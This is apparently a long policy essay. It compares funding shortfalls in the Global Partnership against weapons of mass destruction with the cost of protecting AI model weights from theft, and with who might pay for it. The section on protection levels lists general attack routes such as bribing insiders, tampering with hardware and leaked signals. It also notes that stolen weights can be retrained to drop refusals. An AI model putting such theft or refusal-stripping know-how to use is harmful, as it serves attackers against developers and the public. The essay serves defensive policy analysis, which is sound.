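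The fall from 2020 to 2021 could be entirely a matter of reporting, since four fewer members sent in figures and the average per reporting member stayed at $48 million. The number of members reporting does not by itself explain the jump to $2.1 billion in 2022. If all 17 members that reported that year had matched the 2021 average, the total would have been about $810 million. Either the existing donors spent much more or at least one very large donor had been missing the year before. Higher spending is plausible because Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Davenport writes that the security of the nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia has been a central concern since then. A missing donor is also plausible, because the absence of a report from the United States or Germany would be enough to distort a whole year's total. The Partnership offers two versions of its 2024 list for download,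 and one has a file name indicating that it includes Germany and the European Union, so the other presumably left them out.

Extra members make little difference if they are small donors. In 2023 eight more members reported than in 2022, yet the total fell slightly. In 2025 the number of reporting members dropped from 18 to 15 and the number of projects fell by almost a fifth, while the total value in dollars rose by 63 percent. A few expensive entries must account for that, though the weakening of the dollar during 2025 also contributed. In euros, the Partnership's own totals rose by only 43 percent, from €1.85 billion to €2.64 billion.

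More basically, the values in the 2018 list do not all measure the same thing. Sweden reported the amount for 2018 alone, while Italy and Canada often reported the cost of a project over its whole life, such as C$5 million for an Interpol unit from 2018 to 2022. If such a project appears at full value in each year's list, adding up the years counts the same money several times. Some money could also appear twice within one year. France listed a €3.5 million project in West and Central Africa that the European Union paid for, and Canada listed C$3.25 million that it gave to a US State Department programme.

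Some of the work was not foreign aid. The United States valued its programme for converting research reactors away from bomb-grade uranium at about $95 million, of which only $17.5 million was for international partners. If the total reported for 2018 includes the American entry in full, the other $77.5 million made up 7 percent of that total. In the first decade, Russia was the only member to count large sums spent at home.

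Nobody seems to have checked the sums closely. The appendix converts Africa's total into Canadian dollars at C$1.26 to the US dollar but Asia's at C$1.36, which makes the African figure about C$11 million too low.

The United States is very probably still the largest donor, but its share is uncertain because the 2018 summary breaks down the money by region, not by country. All 18 members together reported less in 2018 than the United States alone had been allocating in 2010, so unless the United States left programmes out of its reporting, its yearly contribution had fallen by at least a quarter. This was probably in large part because the big projects in Russia had ended.

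### The Partnership in 2026

France took over the chair in January 2026. In its opening statement, the Global Partnership (2026) promised to strengthen its governance, look for new members and publicise its work. It also called itself a forum for "burden-sharing", although its members have not agreed how to divide the burden. The working group met in Paris from 11 to 13 February (ISTC, 2026).

The partnership's 344 projects in 2025 reached 158 countries. Nearly half concerned nuclear and radiological security, more than 100 dealt with biological threats and 56 with chemical ones. The work included helping international inspectors look for undeclared chemical weapons in Syria and helping Ukraine counter Russia's use of toxic chemicals. In its outgoing message as chair, Canada also reported a new strategy on technologies such as artificial intelligence, drones and gene editing, and a permanent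 unit to keep work going when the chair changes.

In its evaluation, Chatham House criticised the members more than the projects. It credited the Partnership with a decisive role in reducing the original dangers and warned that its absence would leave a dangerous gap. But the Partnership was no longer a high priority for some members, as their attendance at meetings showed. The Global Partnership's summary also mentions "passive membership", an image as a Western body, and the lack of one compelling problem that all members recognise. The evaluators made 17 recommendations, and the members have promised to reply collectively.

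Much depends on the United States, where Congress sets the funding every year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* notes that Congress has supported these programmes while questioning how they work and their direction. The ten-year promise of 2012 ran until 2022, so an administration or Congress that cut the programmes in 2026 would not be breaking it.

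### Whether dropping the target reduced the money

The first decade produced about $21 billion, including Russia's spending at home. Without that spending, which is the fairer comparison because Russia has since left, the total was $15.4 billion, or $1.54 billion a year. The reported totals for 2018 to 2025 average $1.49 billion a year, almost the same in cash terms. But U.S. prices rose by about a third between the midpoints of the two periods, so the later money bought considerably less.

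The match is partly luck. The annual average was about $690 million for the first four of those years and about $2.3 billion for the last four. Starting the comparison in 2018 also leaves out the six years right after the target lapsed, when its absence should have mattered most. And if the later totals include some multi-year projects more than once, actual spending was lower than reported.

Even a clear fall in funding after 2012 would not show that the missing target caused it. The most expensive work was ending, because Russia had nearly finished dismantling its submarines and its plants for destroying chemical weapons were built or almost built. The training courses and laboratory equipment that followed cost far less. European governments were also cutting their budgets during the debt crisis, and they might well have refused to agree to a second target, or agreed to one and ignored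 it.

The first decade also gives little reason to think that a target makes reluctant governments pay. France and Italy fell far behind their pledges without penalty. The largest increases came when governments were frightened, after the attacks of September 2001 and, if the figures are roughly right, after the invasion of Ukraine. Only the first of these increases had a target.

The evidence that shortfalls became harder to see is much stronger. In 2007 anyone could work out that Italy had paid 3 percent of its pledge. Under the new arrangement, nobody can do this for Italy, France or Germany, because there is no pledged amount to compare their spending with. A member that sends no report may have spent nothing, or may just not have filled in the form. Thirteen of the 31 members sent no report for 2018, including the Czech Republic, Ireland, Poland, South Korea and Switzerland, which had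 all been donors in the first decade. Sixteen sent none for 2025, the year with the highest total on record.

Akbulut anticipated this in 2013. He favoured a loose and flexible Partnership, but he wanted each member to make specific promises with dates and to report its progress, so that others could name and shame those that fell short. The members adopted the flexibility but not the promises. Measuring the effect on funding would require figures for each donor's spending from 2008 to 2017, defined the same way throughout. If Canada and the United States, which still named sums, maintained their spending better than Germany and France, which did not, the loss of a target probably mattered. If spending fell at the same rate in all four countries, the end of the Russian projects is the more likely cause.

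Governments were still pledging money for other projects. In the Deauville declaration, G8 leaders named no sum for the Partnership but welcomed the "substantial financial resources" that countries had just pledged to make the Chernobyl nuclear site safe. In November 2026 the G7 (2026) foreign ministers welcomed another donors' conference for the site, to fund repairs to the structure that covers the ruined reactor. Chernobyl is one site with a definite job, and donors can see whether it is finished. The Partnership's work was similarly definite in 2002, when its members could count shells and submarines. By 2011 they were promising to reduce a danger that might appear anywhere, and it would have been difficult for them to say how much money was enough.

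## The cost of protecting AI model weights and who bears it now

Governments that wanted to share the cost of protecting AI model weights would also struggle to say how much money was enough, because estimates of the cost are few and rough. AI companies pay most of it today and largely decide for themselves how much protection to buy.

### What a thief gains

Model weights are computer files, so a thief can copy them and get a model that works as well as the original without paying to develop it. Development costs much more than the final training run. The research group Epoch AI, cited in *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* (2026), estimated in 2025 that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's $5 billion in research and development spending went on final training runs. Most of the rest paid for scaling, synthetic training data and basic research. Someone who stole the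 resulting models would avoid spending about $500 million on final training and benefit from much of the other $4.5 billion.

Running a stolen model is cheap by comparison. Sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, cost about $500,000, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Together these chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights if each takes one byte. A thief could therefore run such a model for a few users on hardware that costs a thousandth of the $500 million. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips.

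Stolen weights give a rival AI company only a temporary advantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that cost $500 million to train would cost about $170 million to match after one year and $56 million after two, and progress has probably been faster since. In 2025 they thought the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American leaders, so a Chinese rival that stole the best American weights might have gained half a year. A criminal group that could never train such a model itself would gain far more from the theft.

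Police who find stolen plutonium can take it back, but a thief can copy stolen weights any number of times, and the owner has no way to check that every copy is gone. Scher and colleagues accept that weights companies have already published can't be reliably recalled. Their treaty would try to stop people from retraining those models on a large scale, but not from using them.

A company can also monitor how customers use its model and cut off those who misuse it, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. The thief can retrain the copy to stop refusing harmful requests. Someone could then use it in the ways that worry Scher and colleagues, such as for large cyberattacks or the development of new biological weapons.

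Weight security has limits even when it works. It is irrelevant to models whose weights the developer gives away, and it does not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Some of the most valuable secrets are also not in the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, deals with the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which an employee can sometimes reveal in a brief conversation. Companies can keep weights in a few guarded places, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and RAND considers it much harder to contain.

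That difference is a reason to begin with the weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage concedes that states have enormous resources and many possible ways in, and that they need to succeed only once. He still thinks protecting weights in particular is sometimes worth the effort.

### Levels of protection

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. The scale ranks systems by the strongest attackers they could probably stop.

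| Security level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who try many targets and take what is easy |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The researchers identified 38 methods of attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-authored the research. Some methods are ordinary, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery, picking up signals that a machine leaks, and armed break-ins. Each level costs more than the one below because the defender has to block more of these methods at once.

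Nevo, the report's lead author, proposed a national programme to reach level 5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an undated essay that seems to be from 2025. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could make full use of the most advanced models and also defend them against the attacks level 5 is meant to stop. Engineers have since begun drafting a standard for level 5, starting with measures that take years to arrange, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. In July 2026 RAND added a separate five-level scale for algorithmic know-how and listed 44 methods of attack.

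AI companies mostly describe their security in their own terms, which makes comparison difficult. In his essay, Nevo found that under the second version of its safety framework, which was replaced in September 2025, Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found no concrete security commitments in OpenAI's framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had tightened security for Claude Opus 4 under its own "AI Safety Level 3" standard, which was meant to stop most attackers but not the most sophisticated ones.

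These are plans and promises, and a company's real level may be higher or lower. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies do not state their levels publicly, so the speaker could offer only a personal estimate. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, placed most companies at level 2 or 3. If that was right, they could resist ordinary criminals but not a determined state. The post is weak evidence for the end of 2026, because companies may have improved their security since it was written.

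### What strong protection might cost

Nevo gives the clearest published figure, estimating that full-scale data centres at level 5, owned by the American government, would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo does not say how many data centres this would buy, how large they would be or how the money would be divided. The essay also does not separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centre, which a company would have to build anyway. The same problem of additionality made the American pledge of 2002 hard to assess.

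No solid estimate of the extra cost seems to exist, so the next table gives a rough range. It uses the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100 chips and assumes that chips make up half the cost of a data centre. It also assumes that level 5 security adds 10 to 50 percent to the total. Neither assumption is based on published accounts, and the security figure is little more than a guess.

| What needs protection | Cost of chips | Cost of whole site | Extra for security |
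|---|---|---|---|
| Small site, 10,000 chips | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | $60 million to $310 million |
| Large site, 100,000 chips | $3.1 billion | $6.3 billion | $0.6 billion to $3.1 billion |
| Five large sites | $16 billion | $31 billion | $3 billion to $16 billion |

Five large sites would cost about $31 billion in full, which fits Nevo's "tens of billions", so his figure probably covers whole data centres. If governments paid only for the additional security, their bill could be several times smaller. It would rise if the companies needed larger sites or more of them.

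The table leaves out several continuing costs. Nevo's programme would also vet staff, examine billions of lines of code, trace the origin of components and develop hardware that resists tampering. Government hackers would test the defences every three months. The essay gives no price for any of this, or for the small pilot sites that would come first, which would run models but not train them from scratch. A pilot would be the best way to replace the guesses in the table with actual costs.

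Slower research could cost more than the buildings. Guards and fences do little to delay researchers, but cutting their computers off from the internet or restricting who may handle the weights can affect their work every day. If such rules made $5 billion of research 10 percent less productive, the loss would be $500 million, almost as much as the low estimate for a large site. Brundage reports that some people think security against states would slow AI research too much to be worthwhile. To limit the delay, Nevo proposes developing the tools now but using them only when a model becomes important enough to national security.

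How much protection is enough also depends on how much an attacker will spend. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around $1 billion. A state that spent as much on stealing OpenAI's models would have paid twice the estimated cost of the final training runs, but only a fifth of the cost of all the research and development. Theft at that price could still have been worthwhile, so a defence that only makes theft expensive may not be enough.

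### Who pays today

Developers pay for most of the protection because they own the weights and would lose business if a competitor obtained them. They would spend some of this money whatever governments did. But according to Nevo, developers spend less than would be best for society.

A company bears only part of the harm when its model weights are stolen. Suppose a security measure costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, the measure is worth $100 million to the company and $1 billion to society as a whole. The company will not buy it, even though it is worth five times its price to society.

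The other reason is competition. A company that spends heavily on security has less money and time for improving its models, and it falls behind if its rivals do not do the same. Each company might refuse to act alone but accept a rule that applied to all of them. Either a subsidy or a legal requirement would help with both problems, but under a legal requirement the companies would pay.

Governments mainly contribute expertise, testing and research on computer security in general. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds work on automatically rewriting old software in a safer programming language, and Nevo would extend this work to programs AI companies use. The American government also has anti-tampering technology, but has been reluctant to share some of it. Nevo argues that it should license or release more, which might save companies a lot of money at little cost to the taxpayer.

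Britain's latest budget provided £500 million for AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). This was in addition to £200 million from an earlier spending review. The listed purposes do not include protecting companies' weights, although better testing and cyber defence could help indirectly. Britain's AI Security Institute also offers to help AI companies evaluate their models.

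Britain is also tightening its rules. A bill before Parliament would bring data centres under its cyber security law, require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increase the fines for those that fail to comply. Operators would presumably bear the cost of complying and pass some of it on to their customers.

### Who could not afford it

A university or start-up with a research budget of $50 million could not pay even the low estimate for a small site. It could rent space in someone else's secure data centre, but few developers could do so at level 5 until such centres existed. Nevo suggests that the American pilot sites could also serve as emergency shelters for models whose need for strong protection is discovered only after training. This might suit a small developer whose model proved unexpectedly dangerous, if the developer was American or Washington was willing to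 admit foreign ones.

Many governments would also struggle to pay. Britain's £500 million would roughly cover the low estimate for one large site, but only if none of it went to hospitals or councils. Smaller and poorer countries could hardly secure a large site alone. Those with no advanced model of their own may not need to, unless a company stores a copy of its weights there. A company might choose such a country for its cheap electricity despite weak security, and a thief could then steal the weights without breaching a better-protected site.

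Some countries lack relevant rules as well as money. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that South Africa had no rules within the scope of its survey, which covered general-purpose AI models. The government withdrew the one candidate, a draft national AI policy, in April 2026. Foreign money could help South Africa build a secure facility, but would not by itself create a legal duty for companies to use the facility.

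### What AI agreements say about weights and money

The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to the same survey, it applies to AI systems in general and sets no specific duties for general-purpose models. A country that joins therefore takes on no specific obligation to protect those models' weights or to pay for protecting them.

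The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much more ambitious, and it has a funding clause. Its main purpose is to prevent the creation of superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Countries would ban the largest training runs, gather AI chips in declared sites and let inspectors check how they are used. A technical body would coordinate this work under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

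Under Article III, members of the Executive Council would fund the coalition's regular budget through "assessed contributions". Unlike a pledge, an assessed contribution is a share fixed by an agreed formula. The draft leaves the formula to the Council, which decides by consensus, so either founding member could block it. Countries outside the Council would not have to contribute to the regular budget.

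The money would support the coalition's work, not the security of companies' weights as such. The article on training requires the technical body to "maintain robust security practices". The body would need them because inspectors could ask for copies of models trained within a certain size range, including the finished model, which would make the body itself a target for theft. The article on moving chips into declared sites does not specify who would pay for the move or for guarding the sites afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments did not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

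Governments have so far preferred voluntary agreements. In September 2026, G20 members backed an American framework for light AI regulation, and The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that China and Russia supported it. The G20 Information Centre's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) presents AI largely as a source of productivity and growth. The accompanying objectives (G20, 2026) include sharing advice on training workers. Companies and research institutions support these objectives voluntarily, so they cannot oblige a government or company to pay for security.

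Britain wants the G20 to go further when it takes over the presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

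The last aim comes closest to weight security, because stealing weights is one way for bad actors to obtain a model. But the announcement does not mention weights or require anyone to protect them. It also includes no funding for the compact, and the £500 million and £200 million it mentions are for Britain's own programmes. The compact is still a proposal, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Those standards could include a duty to secure weights, with or without money to pay for it.

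In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington kept its chip export controls out of the proposal. The two presidents' summit later that month ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. But the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

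ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the arrangement, neither of which mentions model weights or funding. The descriptions differ mainly in that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The short official account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) doesn't mention weights or funding either. Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

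Weight security would be an awkward subject for the US-China talks on an AI safety alert system. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe accusations of AI theft as part of the background to the talks. Russia and its donors at least feared the same thieves, but Washington and Beijing each have reason to fear the other. A government that helped protect the other's models would be partly funding defenses against its own spies.

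## What a joint funding pledge for AI weight security could expect

No government seems to have proposed that countries jointly pledge money to protect AI model weights. If one did, the Global Partnership would be the obvious precedent, and an argument from it would run like this:

1. Preventing the theft of weights benefits every state.
2. Governments would therefore pay for weight security outside their own borders.
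3. Their pledges would fall short, as they did after 2002.

Nobody appears to have published this argument as a whole. Evidence supports parts of it, but extending it from Russian weapons to AI is an inference.

### Who gains when thieves fail

Almost everyone loses if a criminal group steals the weights of a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the thieves would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a company. An attack using the stolen model could come from anywhere and hit any country, much like an attack with a stolen nerve-gas shell.

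Theft by a government is different because that government would gain at the expense of the owner's country. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary with stolen weights could erase what may be years of technological advantage.

Poorer countries may also doubt that they benefit from weight security. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models can deepen the Global South's dependence on infrastructure concentrated elsewhere. The paper is mainly about models that developers might otherwise publish, and it recommends that governments and multilateral bodies fund trials of protective technology, including protection for weights. Still, a government without access to the best models may not want to pay to secure them.

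The benefit is also short-lived. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best models with published weights were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (reported in Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). With a gap that small, preventing a theft delays criminals by months. That delay can be very valuable if software companies use it to fix their products, but it is less valuable than destroying a shell permanently.

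The first premise is therefore too broad. All states gain from preventing weight theft by criminals, but only the owner's country and its allies gain from preventing theft by a rival state.

### Whether governments would pay abroad

A government can benefit from security in another country without paying for it. In 2006, less than five years after the September 2001 attacks, Wintrol quoted Laura Holgate, a former manager of American assistance programmes, who thought donors had still not grasped how much insecure weapons in other countries threatened them. If they had, Holgate said, they would be doing "a lot more a lot faster". Weight security has had no comparable shock. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

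The American government has tried to improve weight security abroad through rules. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an export rule, since rescinded, that set security standards for the weights of advanced models. The rule also gave other governments an incentive to cooperate, at very little cost to the American taxpayer, by letting those that signed agreements with Washington double their allowance of advanced chips, to as many as 100,000.

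The US government funds AI projects abroad, but largely to win customers. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, an advocacy paper, says that two government programmes will finance projects across the full range of AI technology and that these will bring jobs and exports. Guarding a foreign company's models for the general good is a very different purpose.

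The Global Partnership has discussed AI but has not taken up weight security. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) reports on a three-day workshop that Canada arranged for the members in June 2025. The participants suggested regular reviews of new technology, a common way of assessing risks, closer contact with companies, and work on drones and vaccines, but they did not suggest paying to protect weights.

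Some of the Partnership's other work has come closer to AI weight security. When Britain chaired the Partnership in 2013, it made "responsible science and information security" one of its four themes, according to the UK government. In 2025 members paid for projects on cyber vulnerabilities in technologies such as small nuclear reactors, Davenport writes. So members accept that some information needs protection, at least when it concerns weapons or nuclear plants.

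Governments might pay more readily if they got a model in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Its members would jointly acquire a computing cluster and train an advanced model on it. If security were good enough, they could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member country. Each government would be buying access to a model as well as security, so it would have a reason to pay even if the others would pay without it. But every extra copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

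The second premise is therefore the weakest of the three. Governments have rarely paid for work abroad because of a shared benefit alone, though they may well pay if a serious theft frightens them or if they get something for themselves.

### Why payment could be harder than in Russia

Shortfalls after 2002 varied greatly between donors, so the third premise depends on whether the conditions that delayed payment in Russia would recur. Some of those conditions would probably be worse for AI weight security.

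Russia's submarines and shells stayed where they were until the money came, so donors that paid late left the danger in place for longer but still got submarines dismantled. In June 2010 the G8 expected the last retired submarine to be dismantled by 2012. AI companies, by contrast, keep replacing their models. If two governments spent two years negotiating how to protect a particular model, published models would probably surpass its cyber skills before the first payment. A secure building would stay useful for longer because the company could put its next model there.

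Russia could plausibly say in 2002 that it needed help, but the leading AI companies have a weaker case. OpenAI spends billions of dollars a year on research and development, and the Canadian or Italian government would struggle to explain to its parliament why taxpayers should pay for the company's security. Universities and small developers are closer to Russia's position. According to Wilton Park, start-ups may know less about their vulnerabilities than the leading firms do, and smaller companies have few resources for working with governments.

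Donors would also want to inspect the security they had paid for. Similar demands caused trouble at Russian warhead stores, and AI companies have trade secrets to protect as well as defences. Access is already contentious between close allies. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. The reason given was "because they're American companies". Auditing the site that holds a model requires more access than testing the model, so a foreign auditor would probably meet at least as much resistance.

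The difficulty would be greater still with a rival state. Scher and colleagues made verification central to their draft treaty because the United States and China do not trust each other. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware that keeps weights locked inside it could also help countries verify promises about how they use a model. If such hardware worked, a donor might be able to check some of what it had paid for without seeing any secrets. The donors in Russia had no equivalent at the warhead stores, but they were funding existing technology such as fences, while this hardware still has to be developed.

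Finally, work in Russia and Ukraine often brought donors something besides protection from terrorists, such as cleaner seas for Norway. Of the €502 million that the European Union had spent by 2007, €311 million went to the safety of nuclear installations, according to the Global Partnership Working Group's *GPWG Annual Report 2007* (2007). More than half of that was for Ukraine, whose 1986 disaster at Chernobyl had sent fallout across Europe. Better security at a data centre in California would give European voters no such visible benefit, though contracts for European security firms might be the nearest substitute.

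### A worked example: $1 billion over five years

Suppose several governments together pledge $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, for weight security outside their borders. They cannot spend anything until they have settled the legal terms, and after that each may pay less per year than it promised.

The donors' past payments give a range for the second problem. France paid about 12 percent of its promised yearly amount between 2007 and 2010, if its 2010 total was in euros. Canada paid 79 percent in 2007 and 2008. The European Union's highest payments exceeded its promised yearly amount, so the high rate here is 100 percent. The first problem delayed some countries in Russia by three to four years, while others began sooner. The table shows how much of the $1 billion the donors would have paid after five years.

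| Rate of payment once work starts | No delay | Two-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (12%) | $120 million | $72 million | $48 million |
| Middle (79%) | $790 million | $474 million | $316 million |
| High (100%) | $1 billion | $600 million | $400 million |

The middle rate with a two-year delay seems the most reasonable single guess. It is close to the combined record of the foreign donors other than the United States. By June 2007 the European Union and the other six G7 countries had paid about 25 percent of their combined pledges, at May 2005 exchange rates, when an even pace would have required 50 percent. If a new group also paid half of what was due, $1 billion in pledges would yield about $510 million. If the United States promised half of the $1 billion and matched its early record, the total would be about $620 million.

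These estimates could easily be too high. They assume that governments pledge the full $1 billion, whereas America's allies never pledged their full $10 billion. The rates also come from work that Russia wanted and that often benefited the donors directly. But a shorter deadline might make governments move faster, and a late donor could still pay after the five years.

By the rough costs estimated earlier, $474 million would not pay for the extra security at one large site, though it might pay for it at one to seven small ones. This would make little difference to the biggest companies, but a few small secure sites could matter a great deal to developers who have none.

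The result looks very different if the companies' own money counts, as Russia's did in the $21 billion. Suppose the companies the pledge is meant to help already spend $300 million a year protecting their weights and raise this to $350 million. Both figures are invented because companies publish too little to give real ones.

| What counts | Total after five years | Share of the $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
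| Government payments | $474 million | 47% |
| Government payments and the increase in company spending | $724 million | 72% |
| Government payments and all company spending | $2.2 billion | 222% |

Under the last way of counting, governments could announce $1.75 billion without paying anything. The objections to counting Russia's money apply more strongly here, because Russia, at least, was one of the governments that made the 2002 promise.

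### Remedies

With assessed shares, each government would know what it owed, which the G8 never specified. But publishing the shares has little effect if governments can ignore them. In 2005 Aidspan, which monitors the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, compared each donor's pledge to the fund for 2006 and 2007 with its "fair share." The pledges came to $3.3 billion out of $7.8 billion, or 43 percent. France had pledged 94 percent of its share, Britain 92 percent, Japan 69 percent and the United States 23 percent. Aidspan listed no pledge from Canada.

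France and Japan had been among the worst payers in Russia, and Canada and the United States among the better ones. This compares pledges in one case with payments in the other, but it suggests that a government's generosity depends on how much it cares about the cause. A formula based on income does not change that.

A treaty could make the shares binding, but governments may still keep security out of the compulsory budget, as they have at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's members pay assessed contributions every year, while its Nuclear Security Fund depends on additional voluntary contributions, according to the Arms Control Association.

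An agreed baseline would prevent some of the arguments about whether money was new. It should state each donor's earlier spending, the currency and the year whose prices apply. Even the price year can cause a dispute. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2010) accused the G8 of stating its 2005 aid promises in current dollars, without adjusting for inflation, to make the shortfall look smaller. Now is a good time to set a baseline for weight security, because governments seem to spend almost nothing on protecting weights abroad and the baseline would be close to zero. Setting one for companies would be much harder, because they would have to reveal what they spend and would have a reason to understate it.

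Canada's entries in the 2007 annual report are the best evidence for settling legal terms first. Canada had committed C$98 million to three projects at Shchuchye under Britain's existing agreement with Russia, and by March 2007 it had spent 99 percent of this. It had spent none of the C$65 million it had set aside for disposing of Russian plutonium, while the donors were still negotiating an agreement. France was waiting for the same agreement before spending €70 million.

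For weight security, the terms would have to cover access to sites, liability if an inspector leaked something, and who keeps the equipment if a company is sold or moves abroad. Governments could settle these terms before naming a sum, which in the example would raise the middle forecast from $474 million to $790 million. But the money would not necessarily arrive earlier, because the five years would start later. Waiting could also shrink the pledge. The leaders of 2002 might have promised less if they had first spent three years negotiating liability clauses while the shock of the September 2001 attacks faded.

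Pooled projects have a good record too. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development ran a fund to clean up nuclear sites in north-west Russia. By 2007 Canada, the European Union, Denmark and Finland had paid their commitments in full, including C$32 million from Canada and €40 million from the European Union. France reported its whole €40 million as contracted or appropriated. A pool can also accept money from outside government. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative gave $1 million towards the Shchuchye railway, in particular for a bridge over the river Miass.

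Donors can transfer money to a fund long before the work is finished, and some of the facilities that the fund was helping to pay for were years from completion. Pooling also did not help the plutonium project, where several donors had money ready but no agreement under which to spend it. Pooling seems to work best when the donors have already agreed on a manager and the legal terms. For AI, donors could pool money to build one secure site that universities and small developers from all the donor countries could use.

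Publishing what each donor spends would help only if the donors counted in the same way. The Global Partnership Working Group warned on the cover of its 2007 figures that each country had supplied them in its own format. Denmark's database recorded only commitments, so Denmark assumed in its report that all of them had been spent. Belgium listed work from 1999, although the Partnership began in 2002. France reported money "contracted or appropriated", so it may have paid less than the 14 percent of its pledge that it appeared to have paid by then.

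A detailed list of weight security purchases could help a thief, so governments could publish the amounts and keep the details confidential. The Global Partnership already has a secure website where members exchange sensitive information.

### The case for no pledge

One official from a G8 country, interviewed for the Arms Control Association's 2013 review, thought that pledging fixed amounts for ten years would be difficult and could deter potential members. A more basic objection for weight security is that the companies can pay. If a government makes a security standard compulsory for every developer of advanced models, taxpayers need not fund anything. A subsidy might just replace money that the companies would have spent. If they cut their own security budgets by the same $474 million that governments contributed, the weights would be no safer.

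Governments can also help without spending much. In June 2026, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed that American competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information or assistance on AI security risks. Companies could then warn one another about an attack or help a weaker firm repair its defences. The proposal would not fund a secure site for a firm that cannot afford one, or make a careless company accept help. But it would avoid delays like those that Italy's budget and Russian customs caused for the Global Partnership.

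A pledge can even make a problem look solved. The Taipei Times commentary complained that when the G8's aid promises fell due in 2010, the summit communiqué left out the ones the G8 had missed. Leaders who had announced $1 billion for weight security might feel less pressure to pass a law that AI companies disliked.

Jenkins, however, valued the 2002 pledge because governments had turned it into real activities whose progress others could assess. The chemical weapons plants fit that description, and regulation alone would leave some similar practical gaps. A US law does not bind a developer in another country, and a strict standard could keep universities from working on advanced models.

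The 2002 model therefore seems poorly suited to a general pledge for weight security, at least while the largest companies can pay for their own. A small fund for a shared secure site has a better chance of succeeding, because its members would be allies, the site would serve developers who could not afford one themselves, and donors could see whether it was finished. They could call the fund a pledge, but only government payments should count towards it.

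A serious theft of AI weights could change the politics quickly, as the attacks of September 2001 did. Governments might then promise much larger sums within months and find, as Italy and France did, that they had no legal means of spending them. They could draft the legal terms for spending such money now, without promising any.
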